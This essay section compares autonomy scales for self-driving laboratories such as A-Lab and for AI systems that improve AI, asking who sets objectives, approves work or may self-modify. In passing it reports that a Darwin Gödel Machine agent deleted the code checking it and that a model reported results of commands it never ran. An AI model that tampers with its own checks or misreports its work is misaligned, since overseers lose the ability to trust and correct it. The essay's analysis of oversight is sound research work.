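One reply is to read people's roles from how the system is built. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten applications of AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, without running any of them. An AutoGen setting determines whether an agent consults a person after every step, only about when to stop, or never. Three raters inspected the code and put seven of the ten applications in the "never" group. Their agreement on this question was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is the agreement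 expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Their agreement on what actions the agents could take was only 0.30. The figures are rough because there were so few applications, but they suggest that a person's role is at least no harder to read from code than the actions an agent can take.

The rating was not always clear from the code. Two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each had one sub-agent that consulted a person, while the others did not. The raters classed Dream Team as never consulting its user and GraphRAG as always doing so. Cihon and colleagues also doubt whether approval after every mouse click is equivalent to approval after several searches. Feng and colleagues note that code doesn't capture how people and agents actually interact.

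Their alternative, "assisted evaluation", starts by running the agent on a benchmark with no help. If the agent reaches a chosen pass mark, it is L5. If not, a user joins in, first only to approve steps, then to advise, and so on, until the agent passes, and the amount of help it needed determines its level.

Assisted evaluation makes an agent's level depend on its capability again. If the pass mark were 40% on SWE-bench, the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent (20%) would fall short of L5 and its best descendant (50%) would reach it, even though nobody's role had changed. Assisted evaluation measures the least help an agent needs, which is useful to know before removing a reviewer, but it can't show whether a reviewer is present.

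Inspecting the code of a loop inside a company would answer only part of the question. The code may show that the loop waits for approval before it keeps a change, but company rules, rather than software, usually determine who can release a model. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents, which for many business agents didn't show whether anyone could monitor individual runs. They also left out products that companies use only internally, such as the loops AI companies run to help build their next models.

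## What do the scales for self-driving laboratories grade?

In a self-driving laboratory, robots run experiments and software uses the results to choose the next ones. This is closer to an improvement loop than a car or a report-writing agent is, because each round of experiments builds on the last. In *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) group robotic laboratories with programs that search for better algorithms. They write that such systems generally assume someone has already specified the task, the constraints and the evaluation criteria. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes the same assumption.

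Scientists have published autonomy scales for self-driving laboratories since at least 2020. Three of them appear to give A-Lab, in Berkeley, California, three different levels, mostly because they count different human functions.

### How A-Lab works

A-Lab makes inorganic compounds, such as oxides and phosphates, by mixing powders and baking them. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 17-day run in which A-Lab tried to make 57 compounds. The researchers chose these from databases of materials calculated to be stable. They removed any with radioactive, toxic or extremely rare elements, kept 146 that should not react with air, and picked the 57 whose ingredients were easy to get.

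For each compound, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients by analogy with similar known materials, and a second model proposed a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, baked them, ground up the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction, which identifies crystals from the way they scatter X-rays. Other models used the resulting patterns to estimate how much of the target compound each sample contained.

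If no recipe yielded more than 50%, a learning algorithm took over. It identified which pairs of substances had reacted along the way and looked for routes that left more energy to drive the final step. For one calcium iron phosphate, it learned to avoid routes through two compounds that left only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom for the last reaction. It found a route that left 77 thousandths, and the yield rose by about 70%.

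A-Lab tested 353 recipes and made 36 of the 57 compounds. Recipes modelled on the literature produced 30 of those compounds, so learning from its own experiments added only six.

People and machines divided the work much as they did in the Darwin Gödel Machine:

| Function | A-Lab | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | Researchers chose the compounds and the 50% mark | Researchers chose the programming tasks |
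| Defining the search space | Researchers limited the ingredients and the procedures | Researchers let agents edit their own code but not the language model or the archive |
| Proposing variants | Software proposed each recipe | A model diagnosed a failure and an agent rewrote its code |
| Evaluating them | Software read the X-ray patterns; people analysed those it fitted poorly | Software ran the tests |
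| Selecting among them | Software followed the researchers' rule for when to stop and what to try next | Software followed the researchers' lottery for choosing parents |
| Deploying the result | Researchers decided what to publish | Each working agent could produce successors without approval |

People also did chores that a software loop doesn't have. They loaded the powders, cleaned the sample holders and dealt with hardware faults.

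The limits the researchers set affected what A-Lab could achieve. A-Lab failed to make eleven of the compounds because the reactions were too slow. A chemist would normally regrind the sample and bake it longer or hotter, but A-Lab's algorithm didn't have that option. The researchers did this by hand and made two more compounds. The algorithm could narrow its own search, sometimes ruling out up to 80% of the possible recipes because their outcomes were already known, but it could not add a procedure.

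### Scales for laboratories

Beal and Rogers (2020), in *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering*, adapted the driving levels for laboratories that engineer organisms, treating the scientist as the driver and the equipment as the vehicle. The main boundary is at Level 3, where the machine can run several cycles of designing, building and testing without help, and people step in only for anomalies and at the end of a batch. Garcia Martin, Radivojevic and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology*, treat Level 3 as the minimum for a self-driving laboratory. They also write that the concept "requires full autonomy from humans", which is hard to reconcile with people still handling anomalies at Level 3.

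At Beal and Rogers's Level 5, the scientist becomes a manager who sets goals and receives results. This follows the driving scale, which also leaves the choice of destination outside the task. Beal and Rogers record a system's scope separately from its level, since a machine might run one kind of test or many. They say two early robot scientists, Adam and Eve, "arguably" reach Level 4, but compare such demonstrations to cars on a closed test course.

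Later papers on chemistry and materials often use a five-level version that drops Level 0 and starts at assisted operation. The boundaries between its levels are not very firm. Beal and Rogers put a mobile robot that chose its own chemistry experiments at Level 3, while *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* puts what appears to be the same robot at Level 4. In that review, a Level 3 system needs a person when conditions are unexpected and a Level 4 system can adapt, so the level depends on how much trouble the raters expect.

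Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, use four degrees instead of numbers and define each by what a person does:

- **Piecewise:** a person carries the data from the equipment to the algorithm, and the algorithm's next choice back to the equipment.
- **Semi-closed-loop:** the two communicate directly, but a person has to step in between experiments, for instance to take a measurement or reset the equipment.
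- **Closed-loop:** experiments continue without any human intervention.
- **Self-motivated:** the system also defines its own scientific objectives. Volk and Abolhasani wrote that no platform had achieved this.

Their scale separates running the loop from deciding what it is for, which Beal and Rogers's scale does not do at any level.

*Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) presents the BASE scale for large shared facilities, where visiting scientists get 48 to 96 hours with an X-ray or neutron beam. They can't spend days training software on site, so it has to work on arrival. A system's BASE level depends on who carries out an experiment and who interprets the data while it runs.

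Its Level 3 depends on speed. The detectors produce raw data that mean little until software has reconstructed them, and the software has to finish in time to act. Le Houx's condition is

$$\tau_{\text{loop}} \le \frac{t_{\text{dynamics}}}{\kappa}$$

where $\tau_{\text{loop}}$ is the time to read the detector, analyse the data and move the equipment, $t_{\text{dynamics}}$ is the time in which the sample changes noticeably, and $\kappa$ is a safety factor of at least 10. A crack that grows by one micrometre a second, imaged in steps of a tenth of a micrometre, changes noticeably every 100 milliseconds, so the loop has 10 milliseconds. An instrument that takes longer drops to Level 1, and merely records. The same software could therefore be at Level 3 with a slow crack and Level 1 with a fast one.

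Le Houx doesn't recommend Level 5 for shared facilities, because a failure at a beam could be very expensive and the experiments vary so much that letting software choose what to investigate would be an unacceptable risk. He prefers Level 3, which saves beam time by measuring only the informative parts of a sample, and Level 4, where a person can veto major changes of plan. Even Level 4 would require a safety case, an argument with evidence that the system is safe, because the system acts on probabilities and could damage equipment or a unique sample.

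*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) is a survey by Ross King, who led the work on Adam. His scale covers both self-driving laboratories, which may do no more than optimise something, and "AI Scientists", which form explicit hypotheses and revise their beliefs. Unlike Beal and Rogers, he gives the top level only to a system that can identify important problems for itself.

| Level | Beal and Rogers | Le Houx (BASE) | King |
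|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do nearly all the work | A person operates the instrument | AI carries out calculations and searches on request |
| 1 | Machines help with single laborious tasks | The system follows a fixed script | The system does one bounded task |
| 2 | Systems check their own work and fill in details of a plan | The system adjusts focus or alignment from simple readings | The system joins several tasks, but people repeatedly select and approve |
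| 3 | The machine runs several cycles alone; people handle anomalies | The system finds features the user asked for, within set conditions | The system runs a closed loop within a predefined question and experimental space |
| 4 | The machine does all routine work; people interpret results and adjust plans | The system plans work across many samples; a person can veto | The system forms its own subsidiary questions within a broad domain |
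| 5 | People set goals and receive results | The system forms and tests hypotheses without people | The system finds important problems and invents methods |

### Three levels for A-Lab

In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) put A-Lab, Adam and three other platforms at level IV of the five-level version because these platforms design, run and analyse experiments with minimal human intervention. This is a fair description of A-Lab's 17 days, and it suits the paper's purpose of helping people repair laboratory faults by remote control. The rating also agrees with Beal and Rogers's Level 4, because A-Lab did the routine work while the researchers interpreted the failures and changed the plan by regrinding samples.

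Le Houx cites A-Lab as a demonstration of Level 5 and says its loop runs "entirely independent of human supervision". The A-Lab paper doesn't support the word "entirely", since people refilled powders and analysed some of the X-ray patterns. Whether the rest of the claim holds depends on what counts as a hypothesis. If a hypothesis is a guess that certain powders will produce a certain compound, A-Lab formed hundreds and learned from the results. But the hypothesis that these 57 compounds could exist came from databases and the researchers' filters. BASE is mainly about who moves the equipment and who interprets the data. A-Lab ranks at or near the top because the machine did nearly all of both.

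King lists A-Lab among self-driving laboratories without giving it a level. His Level 3 seems to fit, because humans at that level "specify the objective, available actions and operational boundaries", and A-Lab's researchers did all three. Level 4 requires a system to formulate subsidiary questions. A-Lab's algorithm investigated which pairs of ingredients react with each other, but only to find a better recipe for a compound on the list.

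These sources agree fairly closely about what the robots and software did. They assign different levels because they treat people's choice of search space and objective differently. Wu and colleagues count the work that people do during a run. King also counts the decisions people made before it, and those decisions keep a laboratory at Level 3 however little help it needs afterwards. Wu and colleagues' level is more useful for deciding whether to leave a laboratory running overnight, while King's is better for working out who is in charge of the research.

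The difference also arises with platforms other than A-Lab. *Automated navigation of condensate phase behavior with active machine learning* describes one that maps the conditions under which molecules condense into droplets. Its developers rate it Level 4, explaining that humans only have to define the initial search space. On King's scale, the fact that humans have to define it would be a reason to put the platform at Level 3.

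*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) draws the same distinction by treating research as three nested loops: a computational one, an experimental one around it, and a scientific agenda around both. An agent closes a loop if it completes the whole cycle without a mandatory human step, and its level depends on the outermost loop it can reliably close. Closing the experimental loop gives L3 and closing the agenda loop gives L4. The scale is for agents built on language models, but by the same test A-Lab closes the experimental loop and leaves the agenda open, which again gives Level 3. "Mandatory" refers to ordinary operation, so chores such as fixing a jammed robot don't count as mandatory steps in the way that approving the next experiment would.

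### Autonomy and the value of the results

The first version of the A-Lab paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, claimed 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledge that others raised concerns about the compounds' identification and novelty. The corrected paper claims 36 of 57, and its title no longer includes the word "novel". Four more compounds that A-Lab reported as successes are now inconclusive, because their X-ray patterns are too similar to those of known substances. Earlier papers had reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

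None of this changed A-Lab's autonomy, because the robots and software did the same jobs during those 17 days whether or not the compounds were new. King recommends reporting autonomy separately from capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk. He notes that a Level 3 system might make an important discovery while a Level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work.

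The correction does show that people still made the final decision on what counted as a result. A-Lab's own reading of the X-ray patterns was good enough to guide its next experiment, but the researchers rechecked every pattern by hand before making their claims. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) accounts for this in its scale from L0 to L4. At L2, an AI may carry out large parts of the research, but people keep the authority to verify and accept it. A-Lab would probably be at L2, lower than on any of the other scales, because this scale gives more weight to the final evaluation than to the work before it.

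### Moving the scales to AI development

Most of the physical difficulties disappear when the experiments are software. Wu and colleagues had people use a remote-controlled arm to finish an interrupted transfer, replace a missing vial holder and pick up a dropped vial, none of which an AI improvement loop would need. BASE's time limit also has no real counterpart, since an AI model doesn't degrade while the loop analyses it.

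A physical laboratory can run more experiments in a day than a software loop. A-Lab tested about 21 recipes a day by baking up to eight samples at a time in each of four furnaces, while the Darwin Gödel Machine produced roughly six agents a day. But a powder still needs four hours in the furnace, and a second A-Lab would need its own robots, whereas a company can copy a software loop onto any spare computers.

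One problem that seems specific to physical laboratories also arises in AI systems that improve AI. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that a laboratory closes its loop only if it records the actual conditions of each experiment. Otherwise it learns from what the software ordered, which may differ from what was done to the sample. The Darwin Gödel Machine had the same problem when a language model wrote out the results of commands it had never run.

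Closing the loop is also much easier in software, where a short program can run a test and start again. In a laboratory, someone has to build robots that can move powder from a mixer to a furnace to a detector, so Beal and Rogers had reason to make the closed loop their main boundary. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that automate research, makes the closed loop its top level, L4, and finds nine systems there. Seven had released code that showed a mechanical loop, such as one that reruns an experiment when a score is too low. For another, the only evidence was its developers' claim. Only one, a laboratory system from 2020 that took physical measurements, had outside validation. A closed loop therefore shows less in AI development than in chemistry, and the level has to depend more on who set the limits of the search.

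The Darwin Gödel Machine is at Level 3 by King's criterion, the same as A-Lab, because people fixed the question, the permitted changes and the boundaries. Beal and Rogers's scale, read literally, would put the same system at Level 5, because people set a goal and received the results. Anthropic's project, in which Claude agents designed every experiment for an open problem in AI safety, is closer to King's Level 4.

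The criterion is hard to apply because every search space has limits and King gives no test for when a "predefined" space becomes a "broad" domain. Size alone can't be the test, because the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents had a vast space of programs to search but could not change the model they ran on. For AI development, it would be more informative to ask whether the system can change the limits itself. A-Lab, for example, could not add regrinding to its procedures, however many recipes it tried.

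*ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open language model, includes a five-level rubric for AI experimentation with a similar boundary. At L4 the system plans and runs successive experiments towards research objectives set by people, and at L5 it identifies the research questions.

King also writes that nature is honest, meaning that the physical world isn't trying to deceive the scientist. The A-Lab correction shows that software can misread a sample, but the sample could not have tampered with the detector. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, however, deleted the code that was checking it. A scale for AI that improves AI therefore can't assume, as a laboratory scale can, that the thing being measured won't tamper with the measurement.

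Volk and Abolhasani recommend reporting two further figures, which would also be useful for improvement loops. One is how long a system runs with and without help. One of their chemical systems needed a fresh ingredient every two days but could otherwise run for a month, so they report two days unassisted and a month assisted. An AI company could similarly report how long a loop runs before an engineer has to repair it. The other figure is the accessible parameter space, meaning which settings the system can vary and how far. Volk and Abolhasani checked 17 published studies of self-driving laboratories, and none gave quantitative information on it.

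## Which scales grade the human share of AI development?

Scales for cars, agents or laboratories need adapting before they can grade AI development, but several groups have written scales specifically for it. These scales are largely similar at the lower levels, where a person does the work with some help from software, but they differ at the highest level. In one, nobody approves the output at that level, in another the AI chooses its own objectives, and in a third it modifies itself.

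### Automating the steps of building a model

The forerunner of these scales grades automated machine learning (AutoML) tools, which do part of the work of applying machine learning to a practical problem. *AutoML to Date and Beyond* (Karmaker, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) splits that work into steps and places each tool on one of seven levels according to the steps it automates.

| Level | What the software does | Example |
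|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; people write all the code | Programming languages |
| 1 | Trains a model with a ready-made algorithm | A library for one type of model |
| 2 | Also tries out and tunes alternative models, as a separate step | WEKA |
| 3 | Trains and tunes in one joint step | Auto-WEKA |
| 4 | Also turns raw data into informative inputs | MLBazaar |
| 5 | Also builds the labelled examples for training and testing | ComposeML with a Level 4 tool |
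| 6 | Also formulates the prediction task, summarises the results and makes recommendations | None |

Karmaker and colleagues illustrate Level 4 with a wind energy company, where a data scientist has to spend long hours with the company's experts to learn which readings from the turbines' sensors point to a failure. A Level 4 tool builds indicators of failure from the raw readings and can ask the experts to check them. A Level 5 tool would also assemble the training examples, which requires a definition of "failure" that a computer can apply.

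The example for Level 6 is a hospital that wants to use recordings of patients' brain activity to predict who is at risk of epilepsy. Doctors would "directly input their goals", and the tool would formulate prediction problems "almost autonomously" and recommend some of them along with their results.

The top level moves a good part of setting the objective to the machine, even though the initial goal comes from a person. Karmaker and colleagues use American flight records from 2015 as an example. A tool could use these records to predict the longest delay among an airline's flights, or which destination will lose the most flights to bad weather tomorrow. The number of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of attributes in the data, so a tool that recommends a few tasks strongly influences what people study. Karmaker and colleagues also cite practitioners who think defining the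 right prediction goal often matters more than choosing the algorithm.

A higher level on this scale doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people take part. The data scientist has less to do as the level rises, but the doctor or wind engineer can use the tool directly, whereas only a specialist can operate a Level 2 tool.

Karmaker and colleagues' scale puts steps in a fixed order, so no level fits Trane and MLFriend, two tools they describe that help people define prediction tasks but don't build the models. The level definitions also leave out deployment and data cleaning, though the paper lists data cleaning as a step in a data scientist's job.

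This scale is a forerunner mainly because it grades the use of machine learning. Karmaker and colleagues give machine-learning researchers as their example of Level 0, because these researchers write new algorithms from scratch. There is also no feedback loop, since a model that predicts turbine failures doesn't help to build the next AutoML tool.

### When nobody approves the output

Epoch AI rates individual tasks in AI development, such as watching a training run for problems, on a scale from 0 to 5 (AL0 to AL5). It rates over sixty tasks and gives no overall level.

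| Rating | The AI's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| AL0: Not used | Adds nothing | Does everything |
| AL1: Marginal | Occasionally helps with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text | Works as before |
| AL2: Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| AL3: Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
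| AL4: Leads | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5: Autonomous | Does the whole task | Has little or no part |

The top two ratings differ mainly in whether a human approves the work. At AL4, the AI is "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while the human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". AL5 means "end to end with little or no human involvement". The functions that pass from the human to the AI between these ratings are therefore evaluating and selecting. A company could rate every task at AL4 while its staff still decided whether to accept each piece of work, which outsiders might not guess from the label "leads".

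Epoch AI treats setting direction as a kind of work to rate and doesn't use it to separate the levels. Envisioning's *O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a glossary entry on the proposal, lists six categories of task: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. An AI at AL5 on a task such as deciding which experiment to run next would steer the research, while an AI at AL5 on a monitoring task would notice that a training run had gone wrong and restore it. The level alone therefore doesn't show who is in charge.

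The list's detail matters because tasks in the American jobs database that inspired it can be very broad. The database describes computer research scientists with 15 tasks, and the first, analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI split a task wherever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It went into the most detail on tasks that need research judgment, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for the later stages of training, because people disagree about how soon AI will be good at them. It decided against organising the list by stage of model development, partly because a task like writing experiment code would appear under every stage.

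A list of the tasks researchers do now may become outdated. Epoch AI points out that AI systems might not need to write each other memos and might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. Some tasks could then keep a low rating for years because nobody needed them any more, and the share of tasks at AL5 would understate how much AI was doing.

Chen and colleagues also define the top level of their three-step scale by the absence of human review, but they grade whole improvement methods, and only by who validates the improvements. At that level, the closed loop, the system "generates, validates, and applies its own improvements without human review". The step below, human-on-the-loop, has no clear counterpart in Epoch AI's ratings. For example, an engineer who checks a sample of last week's changes does more than AL5 suggests but doesn't approve outputs as at AL4.

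The definition of that middle step combines auditing with controlling deployment. It doesn't neatly fit a company that stops auditing but still decides when to release each model, or one that audits carefully while its tools go into internal use automatically.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scale takes the objective as given, but they divide the difficulty of handing over research direction into two problems. One is verification, meaning whether anything can reliably check a result. They rank the possible checks from formal proof, the strongest, down to a model's opinion of its own work. The other is "choosing what deserves evaluation at all", which no ranking of checks helps with. A loop could therefore go from the first step to the third with the same person setting the objective throughout.

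Chen and colleagues' history of self-correction suggests that a step up this scale is not always progress. Early systems had a language model criticise and revise its own answers. Later work found that models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and newer systems rely on external checks, such as running the code. Chen and colleagues call this "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability". Reliability does seem to have improved, but it is less clear that autonomy retreated, because a test can run without a person just as easily as a self-criticism can. The quality of the check improved, and a scale of who validates should keep that separate from whether a person was there.

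### When the system sets its own objectives

*ZGCM-1* describes a language model developed with AI agents throughout. It defines the five levels of its rubric for each of 11 kinds of work, from data cleaning to deployment. The right-hand columns show two of these kinds of work.

| Level | General definition | Running experiments | Deploying a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1: Basic Assistance | People direct and do the work; AI helps with single steps | People design and launch experiments; AI helps to interpret results | People deploy; AI suggests scripts |
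| L2: Partial Automation | AI follows a set procedure; people specify it and handle exceptions | AI launches experiments from fixed templates | AI runs a set release procedure |
| L3: Conditional Autonomy | AI adapts routine work; people approve consequential decisions | AI designs routine experiments; people deal with major failures and budget changes | AI manages staged releases; people approve full ones |
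| L4: High Autonomy | AI plans, does and repeats the work within people's objectives | AI plans and analyses one experiment after another | AI releases, scales and rolls back within authorised limits |
| L5: Full Autonomy | AI also finds the objectives and coordinates the stages | AI picks the research questions | AI finds new objectives as models and traffic change |

At L4, the AI "independently plans, executes, and iterates within human-defined objectives and constraints". At L5, it "also identifies research objectives" and coordinates improvement across all stages of development "without routine human direction". The team calls the boundary between them "autonomous objective formation". It offers L5 as a reference point and places none of its own kinds of work there.

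*ZGCM-1* no longer requires human approval at L4, while Epoch AI's scale still requires it at AL4. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make a training run faster without hurting the model's accuracy. The agent works overnight, and its best version goes into use in the morning without anyone looking at it. That is L4 in *ZGCM-1* and AL5 for Epoch AI. If the engineer has to approve the version first, it is L3 and AL4. Two companies that both report "level 4" could therefore differ on whether anyone checks the work.

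The scales can also differ in the other direction. *ZGCM-1* states that L5 does not imply "the elimination of external validation", so a system that picks its own research questions could qualify for L5 even if a person still approved each of its conclusions. The same system would be at AL4 on Epoch AI's scale.

An objective also means different things in different kinds of work, so the top level gives the AI far more control in some rows of the rubric than in others. At L5 in data cleaning, the AI notices new data quality problems and revises its methods to deal with them, but people still chose the purpose of the model that the data is for. At L5 in experimentation, the AI picks the research questions and uses the answers to decide what to study next, which is much closer to directing the laboratory.

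It also contains two conditions, forming objectives and coordinating work across stages, but the phrase "autonomous objective formation" covers only the first. An AI that chose excellent research questions for new training algorithms, but had no role in data or deployment, would meet only that condition. An AI that coordinated every stage towards a goal set by its staff would meet only the second. Splitting the conditions would help, because these are very different systems.

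The team stresses that its levels don't measure productivity, quality or scientific novelty, and that help at a low level may be very valuable. Ordinary software can reach L2, since a script that restarts failed jobs follows a set procedure just as well as an AI agent would.

Anthropic has no numbered scale, but its account of how its own work has changed has five stages:

- **Building the first Claude (2021–2023):** people write the code and documents.
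- **Chatbots (2023–2025):** people ask for short pieces of code and paste them in.
- **Coding agents (2025–2026):** agents write and edit code, sometimes whole files.
- **Autonomous agents (today, as of June 2026):** agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents.
- **Closing the loop ("20XX?"):** agents "could become capable enough to build and train models themselves".

In the first four stages, AI takes over writing code and then running it, so it proposes variants and increasingly evaluates them. The description of the last stage doesn't specify who sets the objective, so an AI that trained its successor to a detailed human brief would seem to qualify. Elsewhere in the essay, Anthropic uses a stricter standard for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system is "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and it identifies judgment in choosing goals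 as the main thing Claude still lacks. It also describes a possible future in which AI does most of the development while people still set directions and judge results. It is unclear whether that future counts as the fifth stage or an advanced form of the fourth.

These stages work better as a history of one company than as a scale, because they are dated and a team at another firm could use chatbots and autonomous agents at the same time. Chen and colleagues place most of the research they surveyed at the third and fourth stages, but they use the stages as vocabulary and say they don't treat the essay as evidence.

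Anthropic also briefly describes a progression in employees' responsibility that could be used to grade more finely how much of the objective people set. A new employee gets a specific task, such as fixing an export button. A more experienced employee gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic puts Claude's engineering work at the middle step, since people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method.

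Even so, the second and third steps are far apart. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions where the researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude that knew how the session had ended compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred the answer from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and the answer from the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. This doesn't show that the models have better judgment than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, and the judge was another copy of Claude.

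The study measures the choice of the next step, which falls between setting an objective and carrying one out. Anthropic describes everyday research as largely a chain of such choices. An AI that made all of them could determine a project's direction without crossing from L4 to L5.

### When the system modifies itself

*ARYA* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) has a six-level scale for how much human oversight each operation of the ARYA system needs, with self-modification at the top. Dobrin and Chmiel run ARYA Labs, a company whose software combines many small models to simulate things like spacecraft and chemical plants, and includes a component that improves the software itself.

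| Level | What the system does | The person's role |
|---|---|---|
| A1: Manual | Nothing; people carry out every action | Operator |
| A2: Propose Only | Proposes an action; a person approves it and carries it out | Decision-maker |
| A3: Human Approve | Proposes an action and carries it out after approval | Approver |
| A4: Auto with Notify | Acts alone and notifies a person | Monitor |
| A5: Full Auto | Acts alone within constraints | Supervisor |
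| A6: Open-Ended Self Improvement | Modifies itself | Auditor |

The first five levels grade approval more finely than the other scales do. A2 and A3 both require a person's approval but differ in who then acts. A4 and A5 require no approval, and the difference between them is whether the system has to report what it did. These distinctions would be useful for an improvement loop, because an engineer who is told about every change can at least object to one.

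A5 is defined as a system that "executes autonomously within constraints", and A6 as "Self-modifying with formal verification". The criterion therefore shifts at A6 from who approves an action to what the action is. Self-modification could also happen at lower levels. For example, a system that proposed a change to its own code and waited for a person's approval would fit A3 in its procedure but resemble A6 in its effect. Self-modification widens the search space of an improvement loop to include the system's own architecture, algorithms and parameters.

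Formal verification here means that a program called Z3 proves mathematically that a change preserves certain safety properties. This is a weaker requirement than that of Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine, which would have required a proof that the change was an improvement. ARYA's software judges improvement by simulating a change and then testing it. A separate program, the Safety Kernel, must also authorise every change, and Dobrin and Chmiel say that no other part of the system can modify the kernel or switch it off.

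Because the definition of A6 includes the safeguard, a system with fewer checks can get a lower level. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own code without approval or proofs, so it wouldn't qualify for A6 and might be only at A5. This grading makes sense if the levels are permissions that a system earns by having safeguards, which seems to be how ARYA Labs uses them, but it would mislead a regulator who wanted to know how much of the work people still do.

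People act as auditors, setting the rules beforehand and looking at the record afterwards, because the loop produces thousands of changes faster than anyone could read them. By default, ARYA's improvement engine evolves a population of 30 candidates over 200 generations, and the five automatic checks on each candidate take roughly 11 to 70 seconds in total.

Several of the handovers that would matter most don't appear in the levels. Dobrin and Chmiel list autonomous goal generation among the system's abilities, but no level mentions who chooses the goals. A rule also changes the search space during operation, allowing larger self-improvements after a good track record and only smaller ones after incidents. A component called the "Constraint Breaker" removes limits that it classes as artificial, though it may not remove safety-critical ones. A rating of A6 gives no information about either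 mechanism.

The white paper is a company's account of its own product, and it is careless in places. It describes the software as in production in three industries and, a few paragraphs later, in seven. These weaknesses matter less for the definitions than they would for a claim that the system works safely at A6. ARYA's military guidance product is set to A3, and the customer can change the setting.

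### One project on several scales

These definitions diverge widely when applied to the Anthropic project in which Claude agents designed every experiment. The agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much each method closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000 in computing. The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

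*ZGCM-1* rates the project L4 because people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. On Epoch AI's scale, designing and running the experiments would be AL5, assuming nobody approved the agents' work along the way, but choosing the problem would be far lower. Chen and colleagues would probably call the project closed while it ran and human-on-the-loop once people had examined the outcome. On ARYA's scale it looks like A5, since the agents ran the research alone but did not modify themselves. These grades can differ even when everyone agrees on the facts, because each scale's top level depends on a different function.

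| Scale | What it rates | Function that defines the top level |
|---|---|---|
| Karmaker and colleagues, Levels 0–6 | An AutoML tool | Setting the objective, in part: the tool turns a person's goal into a prediction task |
| Epoch AI, AL0–AL5 | One task in AI development | Evaluating and selecting: a person no longer approves the output |
| *ZGCM-1*, L1–L5 | One kind of work in AI development | Setting the objective: the AI identifies what to pursue |
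| Chen and colleagues, three steps | A method of self-improvement | Evaluating and selecting: the system validates and applies its own changes |
| Anthropic, five stages | One company's way of working over time | Proposing and evaluating: agents build and train models; who sets the objective is left open |
| Dobrin and Chmiel, A1–A6 | The operations of one company's system | Defining the search space: it now includes the system itself |

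## Which scales grade what the AI may change about itself?

ARYA's scale reaches self-modification only at its last level. Some other scales are about self-modification at every level, and they rank a system higher when a deeper part of it can be changed, whether or not a person is watching. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design better and better systems. In the 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky defined recursive self-improvement as improvement in a system's capacity to improve, not just in its performance on tasks. Roman Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) sorts software into three classes. Some programs modify their own code without getting better, some improve by adapting to their users and surroundings, and recursively self-improving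 programs would also get better at producing their own next version.

### Five levels, from execution to the improver

*The Last AI Built by Humans* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels. It is a preprint by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions. The table takes its level names from *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) and bases its descriptions on CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. The last column applies each level to an invented coding assistant.

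| Level | What the AI controls | Description | Invented coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Execution | Carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed | Runs the engineers' training script |
| 2 | Strategy | Chooses how to upgrade itself | Decides whether to retrain or to rewrite its instructions |
| 3 | Experience | Determines what new information or experience it needs | Writes practice tasks in a language it handles badly |
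| 4 | Adaptation in deployment | Adapts to changes after release | Notices that a popular code library has changed, and updates itself |
| 5 | Inherited improvement mechanism | Persistently refines the methods used to improve AI | Rewrites its way of choosing practice tasks, and its successors use the new one |

According to CNA, an improvement has to outlast the task and pass to successor systems, so a chatbot that corrects one of its answers isn't on this path.

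The AI takes over more decisions across the first four levels, so they overlap with the scales that grade the human share of the work, and CNA calls all five levels "stages of autonomy". But none of the five descriptions mentions a reviewer. If the coding assistant picks its own training method and an engineer approves the result, the assistant still controls strategy on this scale. Level 5 is more about what changes than who decides, because the AI is now altering the process that produces its later improvements.

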